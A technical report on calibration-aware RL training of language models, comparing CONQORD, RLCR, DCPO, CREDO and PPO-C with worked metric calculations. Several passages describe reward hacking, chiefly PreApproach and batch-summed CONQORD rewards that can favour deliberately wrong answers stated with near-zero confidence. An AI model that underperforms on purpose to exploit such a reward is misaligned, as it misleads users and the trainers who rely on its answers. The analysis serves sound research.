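# Separate rewards for answer quality and for stated confidence in language model training

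## Confidence, calibration and the rewards used in training

A language model can give a stated confidence along with its answer to a question, which is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how likely the answer is to be right. A reader might check an answer that comes with 0.4 and act on one that comes with 0.95. Software that links several models together can use the number to decide whether to act, ask the user or stop. These uses depend on the number tracking how often the model is right, which it usually does poorly in current models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three openly available models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses came with a confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at the same few high values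 as the right ones.

Since 2024 several research groups have tried to correct this during training by using two rewards instead of one. A quality reward depends only on how good or correct the answer is, and a confidence reward depends on how well the stated confidence matches that quality or correctness. The designs differ mainly in how fully they separate the two rewards.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish a model's stated confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its own tokens and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can do well on one of these measures of confidence and badly on another. Users see only the text, not the token probabilities, so they have to rely on the stated number and on behaviour such as hedging. Most of the training methods try to improve the stated number.

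### How rewards train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next token from a large body of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers that are scored, usually by a learned model of human preferences or by an automatic check. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

Training on human preferences goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate network, the reward model, then learns from many such pairs to give any answer a number. Tao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When to Trust LLMs*, use the common loss for one pair:

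L = −log σ( R(x, y_high) − R(x, y_low) )

Here x is the prompt, y_high the preferred answer, y_low the other answer, R the reward model's score, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13 (own calculation). A gap of 2 points corresponds to an 88% probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer (own calculation). A single score, such as 3, does not correspond to any probability of being right, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores and would stay the same if every score rose by the same amount. Anyone who wants stated confidence to match such a score therefore has to define first what counts as a match.

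Trainers then use the reward model's scores to train the language model, commonly with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Instead of the raw score, PPO uses the advantage, which is how much better the sampled answer did than a baseline. The baseline comes from another network, the value function, which estimates how much reward to expect. PPO raises the probability of the answer's tokens when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. It also limits how much any token's probability can gain from a single round of updates. Trainers usually also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities drift away from those of the model it started as. The penalty guards against over-optimisation, in which the model learns to produce answers that score well with the reward model without being good.

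*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper relative of PPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). A value function is typically about as large as the language model itself, and GRPO does without it. The algorithm samples a group of G answers to the same question, scores each one, and computes the advantage of answer i from the group alone:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

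where r_i is the reward of answer i and std is the standard deviation. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 answers per question and still took the scores from a learned reward model.

Most later work on mathematics and programming pairs GRPO with an automatic check. A program compares the model's final answer with the known solution and returns 1 if they agree and 0 if not. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) or, more plainly, correctness-only training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls it the standard approach to training reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

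Suppose the model answers one question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65. If all eight had been right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, as a side effect, dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

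In standard GRPO, every token of an answer shares the same advantage. If the model writes twenty lines of reasoning, a final answer and then "0.95" as its confidence, and the answer is right, training makes all of this more probable, including the "0.95", whether or not 0.95 was a sensible confidence to state.

### Measuring whether the confidence is any good

Confidence is calibrated if it agrees with the frequency of success, so that about 70% of the answers given at 0.7 are right. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, write the condition as

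E[a | q = v] = v, for every v from 0 to 1

where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is a property of many answers taken together. A single answer at 0.7 is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that the number was off.

The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with more weight on the fuller bins:

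ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

with n_b answers in bin b and N in total. Zero is best.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the actual confidence values. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

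The Brier score is the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, (q − a)², averaged over the answers. A lower score is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it.

A model that answers ten questions, gets six right, and states a confidence of 0.6 for all ten shows why one metric is not enough. All the answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is exactly 0. But the stated confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust, since it is the same for right and wrong answers. The table compares this model, A, with two others that also get six of ten right. All figures were calculated for this report from invented data.

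| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.8 on five answers (four right), 0.4 on five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.9 on the six right answers, 0.5 on the four wrong ones | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

A and B tie on ECE, although B's confidence scores give some information about which answers are right. C has the worst ECE, but a user who discards every answer with a confidence of 0.5 keeps only right answers. The Brier score ranks C first because it counts both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, the score splits into calibration, uncertainty and resolution. The uncertainty part depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between confidence levels, and higher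 resolution lowers the score, which is better. B's resolution is 0.04, which accounts for its entire lead over A.

Flat confidence of this kind is a hazard in training. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with a reward that included a confidence term, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, because the model kept using only a handful of confidence values. Different kinds of confidence can also have similar ECEs but different resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, a behavioural signal based on consensus and a signal from inside the network. Their ECEs of 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037 were statistically indistinguishable, but the behavioural signal had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Each ECE was pooled over a somewhat different set of questions, so the near-tie is less certain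 than it looks.

ECE can also understate the true calibration error, because confidence that is too high on some answers in a bin can cancel confidence that is too low on others. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning never overstates the true error. ECE values from papers that bin differently are therefore not strictly comparable.

Training needs something that ECE cannot supply, namely a score for each single answer. The Brier score can do this, and it has a further property that makes it attractive as a reward: it is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule takes a stated confidence and an outcome and returns a number. It is proper if its expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. For the Brier score this takes one line. If the answer is right with probability p and the model writes q, the expected score is

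p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Once the model has chosen its answer, it cannot change p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero only when q = p, so an honest report gives the lowest expected score. With p = 0.6, the expected score is 0.24 for a report of 0.6, 0.33 for a report of 0.9 and 0.40 for a report of 1.

The plain distance |q − a|, without the square, lacks this property. With p = 0.6, the expected distance is 0.48 for a report of 0.6 and 0.40 for a report of 1 (own calculation), so claiming certainty scores better than reporting the true probability. Other proper rules besides the Brier score include the logarithmic score, which is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. All of these rules are losses, where lower is better, so a trainer who uses one as a reward flips its sign.

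### Why a reward for correctness gives no reason to state doubt

The correctness-only reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, whatever confidence the model states. A lucky guess therefore receives the same reward as an answer the model can derive reliably, and a confident error receives the same reward as a hesitant one.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain guessing by comparing language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong or blank answer earns none, a student who is unsure should always guess. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0. For example, someone asked for a stranger's birthday does better to name a date, with a chance of about 1 in 365 of being right, than to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining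 is never the best response under this grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. They also examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know".

They propose penalising errors and announcing the penalty. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and one that is 95% likely to be right has an expected score of +0.5 (own calculation). They propose this for benchmarks, but the arithmetic also applies to a training reward, because RLVR grades answers in the same way as the exams.

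Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns whether a model answers or abstains, and should not be extended to the confidence it states. Training that rewards only correctness favours guessing over abstaining. But as Fan and colleagues point out, the stated confidence has no effect on that reward. A model would receive the same reward for its answers if it wrote 0.2 next to all of them, so correctness-only training does not by itself predict overconfidence.

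One likely source of overconfidence in models trained with RLHF is the people who supply the preferences. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns that preference. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and clearly worse calibration after it.

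Under RLVR, the reward doesn't depend on human preferences. The outcome is similar, though the explanation is less settled. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They asked for a confidence only at test time, so training did not act on it directly. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, while AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is chance level. ECE improved from 0.53 to 0.37, but this means little, because a model that wrote 1 next to every answer and was right 63% of the time would also have an ECE of 0.37. Its Brier score would be 0.37 too, the same as Damani and colleagues report. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely moved, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured growing overconfidence under GRPO and likewise warn that ECE can fall during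 training simply because accuracy rises.

This may persist partly because developers seldom check calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for recent releases in nine model families and found that none covered calibration, though they describe their review as illustrative, not exhaustive.

### Where quality and confidence can come apart

The obvious fix is to reward accurate confidence as well, but it should not be the only thing rewarded. If an answer has probability p of being right, an honest confidence report has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), where lower is better. This is 0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. A model can therefore get a perfect confidence score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. To prevent this, training must also reward good answers,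 and the confidence reward must not cancel out that incentive.

A training step can keep quality and confidence separate at four points along the signal's path from the evaluator to the model's parameters.

Training can use separate evaluators, one to score the quality of an answer and another to score how well the stated confidence matches that quality. Tao and colleagues did this in 2024 with a method called CONQORD. They had first tried a single reward model that scored the match between confidence and quality, but accuracy fell.

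Another way to separate the two goals is to write the reward as a sum, with one term for each. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, adds a Brier term for stated confidence to the correctness reward. Writing the terms separately makes it possible to prove results about the incentives. However, GRPO receives only the total, from which it computes a single advantage that it applies to every token in a response.

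Training can also separate answer quality from stated confidence after computing the rewards, in the advantages. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, applies one advantage to the reasoning and answer tokens and another to the stated confidence tokens, so a badly chosen confidence number no longer directly penalizes the reasoning before it.

Finally, the answer and the confidence can be trained with different kinds of signal. Correctness has to go through reinforcement learning because the checker returns only a 1 or a 0, which gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow. In CREDO, the method of Fan and colleagues, confidence is the relative probability of two reserved tokens rather than a number the model writes. This probability varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so an ordinary loss can train it directly while reinforcement learning trains the answer.

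A design that separates answer quality from stated confidence at one stage of training may well merge them again at the next. CONQORD has two evaluators, but it adds their scores into a single reward for PPO. CREDO separates them at two stages, since it also borrows DCPO's token-specific advantages. The separation is still incomplete, because the confidence loss and the correctness reward change the parameters of the same network.

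## One reward model split in two: CONQORD

Tao and colleagues adopted two rewards only after their attempt with a single reward failed. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs, but no dataset records what confidence each answer should have. Reinforcement learning needs only a score, so they kept the usual RLHF procedure and changed what the reward model evaluated.

### A single reward for matching confidence

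They called this first attempt PreApproach, for "preliminary alignment approach". It started from an existing dataset of human preferences, with a better and a worse answer to each prompt. Tao and colleagues attached a high or a low confidence to each answer and labelled the four combinations by whether the confidence suited the answer:

| Answer | Attached confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.9 | Chosen |
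| Worse | 0.1 | Chosen |
| Better | 0.1 | Rejected |
| Worse | 0.9 | Rejected |

CONQORD trained a reward model on these examples to score the chosen combinations above the rejected ones, using the ranking loss for preference pairs. It then used PPO to train Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, on the reward model's scores.

They tested the result on two sets of questions. TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories that can lead a model to repeat common human misconceptions. Natural Questions consists of real Google search queries, and they sampled 500 of them. PreApproach lowered the ECE on both sets but also lowered accuracy.

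The labels don't train the reward model to score good answers above bad ones. A better answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 and a worse answer with 0.1 both count as chosen, so a reward model can fit the data while giving both the same score. Suppose it gives +2 to every chosen combination of answer and confidence and −2 to every rejected one, which brings the loss down to 0.02 per pair. When the language model's best attempt at a question has a 40% chance of being good, the expected reward for that attempt is −0.4 with a stated confidence of 0.9 and +0.4 with 0.1. A deliberately bad answer with 0.1 gets the full +2. Even a best attempt with a 95% chance of being good gets only 1.8 on average when the model states 0.9 (own calculations).

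This gives the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose and state a confidence near 0. Tao and colleagues suggest that, because nothing in the training improved the answers, the model may have taken a shortcut by giving poor answers with low confidence. The model doesn't have to plan this, because PPO raises the probability of whatever scores well, and a bad answer is easier to produce reliably than a good one. The fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the model took this shortcut, though, because training on any reward that ignores quality could let the answers deteriorate, even if the reward doesn't favour bad ones.

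They also argue that because PreApproach's reward model has seen only extreme confidences, such as 0.1 and 0.9, it may learn to treat confidence as a choice between two values and score responses with a stated confidence of 0.6 inaccurately.

### A quality score plus a comparison within the batch

CONQORD, whose name comes from "confidence-quality-order-preserving", has one reward for quality and another for the match between quality and confidence. The quality reward comes from a reward model trained on human preference pairs with the ordinary ranking loss. It scores the prompt and answer without the stated confidence. This is a useful precaution, because Leng, Huang and colleagues later found that reward models used for PPO are biased towards high stated confidence. Their own method, PPO-C, adjusts a preference reward by the confidence.

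The confidence reward, which Tao and colleagues call the alignment reward, needs no second trained model. It is a formula that compares the answers in a training batch with one another. They start from a condition on order: of any two answers, the one with the higher quality score should also have the higher confidence. For answer i, with confidence c_i and quality score R_i, the alignment reward is

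M_i = Σ_{j≠i} (c_i − c_j) × (R_i − R_j)

Each product is positive if the more confident answer of the pair is also the better one, and negative if it is the worse one. The total reward is

T_i = R_i + α × M_i

with α = 0.4 in the main experiments. PPO maximises this total minus the usual KL penalty.

A preference score has no fixed zero. Comparing answers avoids this problem because the formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every quality score in the batch would not change the alignment rewards.

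A batch of four invented answers shows what the formula does (own calculation):

| Confidence | Quality score | Alignment reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 3.7 | 3.48 |
| 0.8 | −1 | −0.1 | −1.04 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | −2 | 3.7 | −0.52 |

For the answer with a stated confidence of 0.9, the three comparisons contribute 0.1 × 3, 0.6 × 1 and 0.7 × 4, for a total of 3.7. The worst answer in the batch gets the same alignment reward as the best, because its low confidence matches its quality as well as the best answer's high confidence matches its own. PreApproach could have given these two answers the same reward, but in CONQORD the quality scores keep them 4 points apart.

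The worst answer still ends up with a higher total than the answer with quality −1, which was better but came with a confidence of 0.8. A designer might accept that in order to discourage confident errors. It is harder to defend giving the decent answer, which had a confidence of 0.3, the same alignment reward of −0.1 as the confident error. That reward is low largely because of the confident error, since it would have been 1.1 if the answer with quality −1 had come with a confidence of 0.2 instead of 0.8. The same answer with the same confidence can therefore earn quite different rewards in different batches, which adds noise to training.

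### What the alignment reward favours

Some algebra shows which behaviour the formula encourages. The derivations and numerical examples under this heading are own calculations. Write n for the number of answers in the batch, c̄ and R̄ for the average confidence and quality, and Cov for the covariance of confidence and quality, which is the average of (c_i − c̄)(R_i − R̄). Then

M_i = n × [ (c_i − c̄)(R_i − R̄) + Cov ]

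and the sum over the whole batch is

Σ_i M_i = 2n² × Cov

In the batch of four, the covariance is 0.225, and 2 × 16 × 0.225 = 7.2, the sum of the four alignment rewards. CONQORD thus rewards covariance between confidence and quality, and covariance depends on the size of the differences as well as their order.

The reward is sensitive to outliers, although Tao and colleagues describe it as robust to them because it preserves order. A reward that counted only correctly ordered pairs would be robust. Suppose the best answer in the batch had a quality score of 10 instead of 2. The order of the four answers would be the same, but average quality would rise from 0 to 2, and the answer with quality 1 would drop from above average to below it. Its reward would then increase with lower stated confidence instead of higher.

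The direction depends on the average because the alignment reward is linear in the answer's own confidence. With the other answers held fixed, raising c_i changes the reward at the rate

n × (R_i − R̄)

which doesn't depend on c_i at all. If the answer is better than average, more confidence always earns more, right up to 1. If it is worse than average, less confidence always earns more, right down to 0. In the original batch, the answer with quality 1 would raise its alignment reward from −0.1 to 2.7 by stating 1 instead of 0.3. The answer with quality −1 would go from −0.1 to 3.1 by stating 0 instead of 0.8. No confidence in between is ever the best one, except when quality is exactly average and every confidence earns the same.

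This holds even when the answer's quality is uncertain. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of a quality score of +2 and a 40% chance of −2, in a batch where the other answers average 0. Its expected score is 0.4, which is above average, so a confidence of 1 gets the highest expected reward, as it would for an answer certain to score 2. If +2 meant right and −2 meant wrong, a proper scoring rule would make 0.6 the best confidence to report. CONQORD's alignment reward is not a proper scoring rule, and it has the same defect as the plain distance between confidence and outcome. Its formula itself favours confidences of 0 and 1, whereas in PreApproach a preference for two values may have come from how the reward model was trained.

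Later experiments also found a linear reward weaker. *LoVeC* (2025) trained models to state their confidence in long answers, using GRPO with a logarithmic reward. It compared this reward with two others, one based on the absolute difference between confidence and correctness (linear) and one on the squared difference. All three improved the match between confidence and correctness, but the logarithmic reward improved it most. The paper attributes this to the logarithmic reward being a proper scoring rule and sharply penalizing overconfident errors. The squared-difference reward is also proper, so properness can explain only the lead over the linear reward.

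CONQORD's formula also does not determine the overall level of confidence, which calibration depends on. Subtracting 0.2 from all four confidences in the example, to give 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, leaves every alignment reward the same. If quality scores are spread evenly around their average, a model that maximised the alignment reward would state a confidence of 1 for about half its answers and 0 for the rest. If that model got 24% of questions right, as Llama-2 7B does on TruthfulQA, its ECE would be at least 0.26, even if it stated a confidence of 1 for every right answer.

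Training with CONQORD reduced that model's ECE to 0.186, which is lower than the ECE at the alignment reward's optimum under this assumption. The model must therefore have stopped short of the extremes. One likely reason is the KL penalty, which keeps the model's stated confidences close to those it gave before training. If so, the improvement in ECE depends on the strength of the penalty and the length of training as well as on the reward.

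Tao and colleagues print two example questions. One is how long to wait before filing a missing person report. Both the original model and the CONQORD model answer 24 hours, a common misconception, but the original model states a confidence of 0.9 and the CONQORD model states 0.0. The other is which US state grows the most peaches. The original model answers Georgia, while the CONQORD model correctly answers California with a stated confidence of 0.8. Two selected examples cannot show how common either pattern is.

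CONQORD also compares scores across all the prompts in a batch, although the ranking loss trains the quality model only on pairs of answers to the same prompt. If the quality model added 5 points to every answer about cooking and none to answers about history, the loss would be exactly the same, but the offset would push confidence up on cooking questions and down on history questions, regardless of the answers' quality. A reward model trained on many prompts may give reasonably comparable scores anyway, but the loss doesn't require this. Comparing only answers to the same question would remove the problem, but the language model would then learn nothing from the comparison about which questions are harder than others.

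### When a better answer could lower the total

The quality reward is there to prevent the shortcut that PreApproach left open. Whether it is strong enough depends on a detail of the implementation. The alignment reward also contains the quality score, so a better answer changes both terms of the total. If the stated confidence and the other answers stay fixed, the total rises with quality at the rate

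1 + α × n × (c_i − c̄)

The 1 comes from the quality reward and the rest from the alignment reward. The alignment part is negative for an answer with below-average confidence, because low confidence is less fitting for a better answer. If the alignment part is below −1, a better answer earns less than a worse one.

The formula as printed is a plain sum over the batch, so the alignment reward grows with the number of answers. Tao and colleagues trained with a batch of 32 on eight graphics processors. If the code takes the sum over all 32 answers, the effect is large. If each processor compares only its own share of four, or if the code divides the sum by the batch size, the effect is small or absent (own calculations, with α = 0.4):

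| How the code computes the alignment reward | α × n | When a better answer lowers the total |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over 32 answers | 12.8 | Confidence more than 0.08 below the batch average |
| Sum over 4 answers | 1.6 | Confidence more than 0.63 below the batch average |
| Average over the batch | 0.4 | Never |

In the unfavourable case, with a sum over 32 answers, a deliberately bad answer could even receive a higher reward than a good answer given with full confidence. Suppose the other 31 answers have an average confidence of 0.9, which is typical of an overconfident model, and an average quality of 0. Leaving aside a part that is the same in both cases, a good answer with quality +1 and confidence 1 totals 2.24, while a bad answer with quality −1 and confidence 0 totals 10.16. Low confidence is rare in such a batch, so the bad answer differs from nearly all the others and receives a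 large alignment reward. The incentive fades as low confidence becomes more common, and it reverses once the average confidence of the other answers drops below about 0.58. With a sum over only four answers, the good answer receives the higher reward from the start, by 1.12 to 0.08 (own calculations).

This is a fault only if the training code takes the larger sum without dividing it. The experiments give some indirect evidence that the problem was not severe. Tao and colleagues trained with α set to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and accuracy hardly changed. If the alignment reward had been strong enough to favour bad answers, accuracy should have dropped as its weight increased. But the KL penalty could also have prevented such a drop, so the test doesn't establish how the code computes the sum.

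### Results on TruthfulQA and Natural Questions

Tao and colleagues applied CONQORD to four open models: Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B. They compared the results with three ways of prompting the same models without CONQORD training. The plain prompt, which the CONQORD models also received, asks for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The top-k prompt asks for the two best answers, each with its own confidence. The third, CoT+Agg, asks the model to reason step by step first. GPT-4 compared every answer with a reference answer and graded it 1 or 0.

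Besides ECE and accuracy, they report the Pearson correlation between confidence and answer quality, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The table gives the TruthfulQA results for the plain prompt, CONQORD, and whichever of the other two prompts had the lower ECE.

| Model | Method | ECE | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Plain prompt | 0.633 | 0.015 | 0.239 |
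| | CoT+Agg | 0.409 | −0.028 | 0.349 |
| | CONQORD | 0.186 | 0.109 | 0.239 |
| Zephyr 7B | Plain prompt | 0.213 | 0.349 | 0.421 |
| | CoT+Agg | 0.227 | 0.395 | 0.501 |
| | CONQORD | 0.147 | 0.399 | 0.370 |
| Mistral 7B | Plain prompt | 0.338 | 0.010 | 0.324 |
| | Top-k | 0.274 | 0.153 | 0.256 |
| | CONQORD | 0.023 | 0.155 | 0.329 |
| Llama-2 13B | Plain prompt | 0.589 | 0.058 | 0.305 |
| | CoT+Agg | 0.370 | 0.068 | 0.510 |
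| | CONQORD | 0.494 | 0.100 | 0.301 |

CONQORD has the lowest ECE for three of the four models and the highest correlation for all four, though in some cases the correlation is higher only by a small margin. Accuracy is almost unchanged for three of the models. On its face, the split achieves what it was meant to, and CONQORD is a clear improvement on PreApproach.

The most impressive result is the fall in Mistral's ECE from 0.338 to 0.023. Little of this comes from telling right answers from wrong ones, since the correlation between confidence and correctness is only 0.155. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.59 if the confidences on right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width (own calculation). The top-k prompt reached almost the same correlation without any training. Training changed the overall level of confidence instead. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy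 by more than the ECE, so the trained model's average must lie between 0.31 and 0.35. A model that wrote 0.33 next to every answer would do as well on ECE. The alignment reward doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence, so it is also hard to credit the formula with finding the right one.

Zephyr began with the most informative confidence of the four models, and training improved it only modestly, from a correlation of 0.349 to 0.399. Tao and colleagues write that CONQORD maintains the base model's performance, but Zephyr's accuracy fell from 0.421 to 0.370, which amounts to 42 of the 817 questions (own calculation). The alignment reward could have caused the loss, but so could the quality reward, since training a model to score well with a preference model can also reduce accuracy.

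For Llama-2 13B, CONQORD's ECE of 0.494 is better than the plain prompt's 0.589 but much worse than CoT+Agg's 0.370. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence was 0.89 with the plain prompt, 0.88 with CoT+Agg and 0.80 with CONQORD (own calculation). CoT+Agg's step-by-step reasoning therefore lowered the ECE by getting far more answers right, while CONQORD lowered it by reducing confidence somewhat without changing the answers. Although CoT+Agg has the better ECE here, its confidence is no better at identifying errors.

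In the comparison with CoT+Agg, the methods may not have answered the same questions. The p-value printed next to CoT+Agg's correlation for Llama-2 13B fits a sample of about 500 questions, whereas the p-values for the plain and top-k prompts fit the full 817 (own calculation). The ranking probably stands, because a random subset of about 500 questions would not produce an ECE gap of 0.12 by chance.

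On Natural Questions, Llama-2 13B had an ECE of 0.389 and an accuracy of 0.504 with the plain prompt, 0.311 and 0.582 with CoT+Agg, and 0.292 and 0.498 with CONQORD. CONQORD's ECE was only 0.019 lower than CoT+Agg's, and its accuracy was 8 points lower. For the 7B model on the same questions, CoT+Agg had slightly higher correlations, but CONQORD had the lower ECE.

The correlations on Natural Questions show one sign that training made confidence more varied. Tao and colleagues also report the Spearman correlation, which uses ranks instead of values. For all three prompting methods with Llama-2 13B, it equals the Pearson correlation, as it would if the model only ever wrote two different confidence values. For CONQORD the two differ, at 0.116 and 0.101, so the trained model used at least three confidence values.

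The correlations are low for all the trained models except Zephyr, for two possible reasons. The language model may not have learned to predict its quality scores, or it may have learned to predict them well, but the scores have little to do with factual correctness. The quality model learned from human preferences between answers, and people may prefer an answer for its tone, detail or helpfulness, whereas GPT-4 graded agreement with a reference. Even confidence that followed the quality score perfectly could correlate with correctness no better than the quality score does. Reporting the correlation between the quality scores and GPT-4's grades would help distinguish the two explanations.

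All the baselines were also prompting methods. Another natural baseline would be to rescale the original model's stated confidences with a formula fitted on other questions, without further training. This can greatly lower the ECE without changing any answer. For Llama-2 7B and Mistral, where most of the gain came from lower stated confidence, it might have achieved much of the same improvement.

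### Changing the weight and using the confidence

The runs with different values of α are the most direct evidence that the alignment reward had an effect. At α = 0, PPO trains on the quality reward alone, so that run is a control for everything else in the procedure. ECE fell steadily as α rose from 0 to 1, and the quality reward can't explain this trend because it was present in every run. CONQORD also had higher accuracy and lower ECE than PreApproach across a range of weights, so the advantage of two rewards over one does not depend on a carefully chosen α. For Llama-2 7B, accuracy on TruthfulQA was 0.2387 both before and after training with CONQORD, so the quality reward kept the answers to these questions from getting worse but did not improve them.

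Tao and colleagues then used the trained model's confidence to decide when to look up information. If the confidence was below a threshold (0.8 for TruthfulQA and 0.7 for Natural Questions), the system retrieved documents related to the question and had the model answer again using them. Otherwise it kept the first answer.

On both datasets, high-confidence answers were more often right, and retrieval clearly improved low-confidence ones. Retrieval sometimes made high-confidence answers worse. On TruthfulQA, it reduced accuracy somewhat, which Tao and colleagues attribute to misleading material in the retrieved documents. A model that retrieves only when its confidence is low can avoid some of this loss and skip unnecessary searches.

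This use suits CONQORD better than a test of calibration does, because a threshold only requires confidence to rank the answers usefully. A model whose confidences were all 0.2 too high would make the same decisions with a threshold 0.2 higher. But someone then has to find the threshold for each dataset, and if Tao and colleagues chose theirs on the test questions, the reported gains are somewhat optimistic. Retrieval would help on many questions even if the system picked them at random, so the confidence contributes only the gain over random retrieval for the same number of questions. That gain is likely to be modest, given correlations between 0.10 and 0.16 for three of the four models on TruthfulQA.

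## Adjusting a preference reward by stated confidence: PPO-M and PPO-C

CONQORD's quality model scores an answer without its stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how reward models behave when the confidence is included, and proposed two fixes that both keep a single reward. PPO-M retrains the reward model to score an answer and its confidence together. PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its score based on the stated confidence during training.

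### How reward models score a stated confidence

Leng and colleagues started with RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. They appended random confidences to the answers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, and added an instruction before the prompt to explain the scale. They then scored the results with ArmoRM, a reward model of the kind used in PPO, and with Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the trained model's own probabilities can serve as a score.

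The table gives the share of pairs in which each model scored the first option higher (percentages are own calculations from the published counts).

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer against worse answer, no confidence | 92% | 75% |
| Better answer with low confidence against worse answer with high | 41% | 64% |
| Better answer with high confidence against the same answer with low | 97% | 60% |
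| Worse answer with high confidence against the same answer with low | 87% | 59% |

The third row is not a fault, since a good answer deserves high confidence. The fourth row is the problem, although a worse answer is not always wrong, so even an ideal judge might not reach 0%. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse answer had high confidence, ArmoRM picked the better answer less than half the time. The other reward models Leng and colleagues tested had the same bias to varying degrees, and it weakened but did not disappear when they removed the instruction.

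Leng and colleagues found that models kept to the top of the confidence scale after preference training, which fits the idea that this bias makes them overconfident but doesn't establish it. In a more informative control, they trained Llama 3 8B with PPO twice, using the same reward model. In the first run no prompt asked for a confidence, and in the second a quarter of the single-turn prompts did. When the models answered without reasoning first, the second had a higher ECE on five of six test sets, including TruthfulQA, where it was 0.548 instead of 0.425. The second model's AUROC was also between 0.50 and 0.52 on every set, so its confidence was almost useless for spotting errors.

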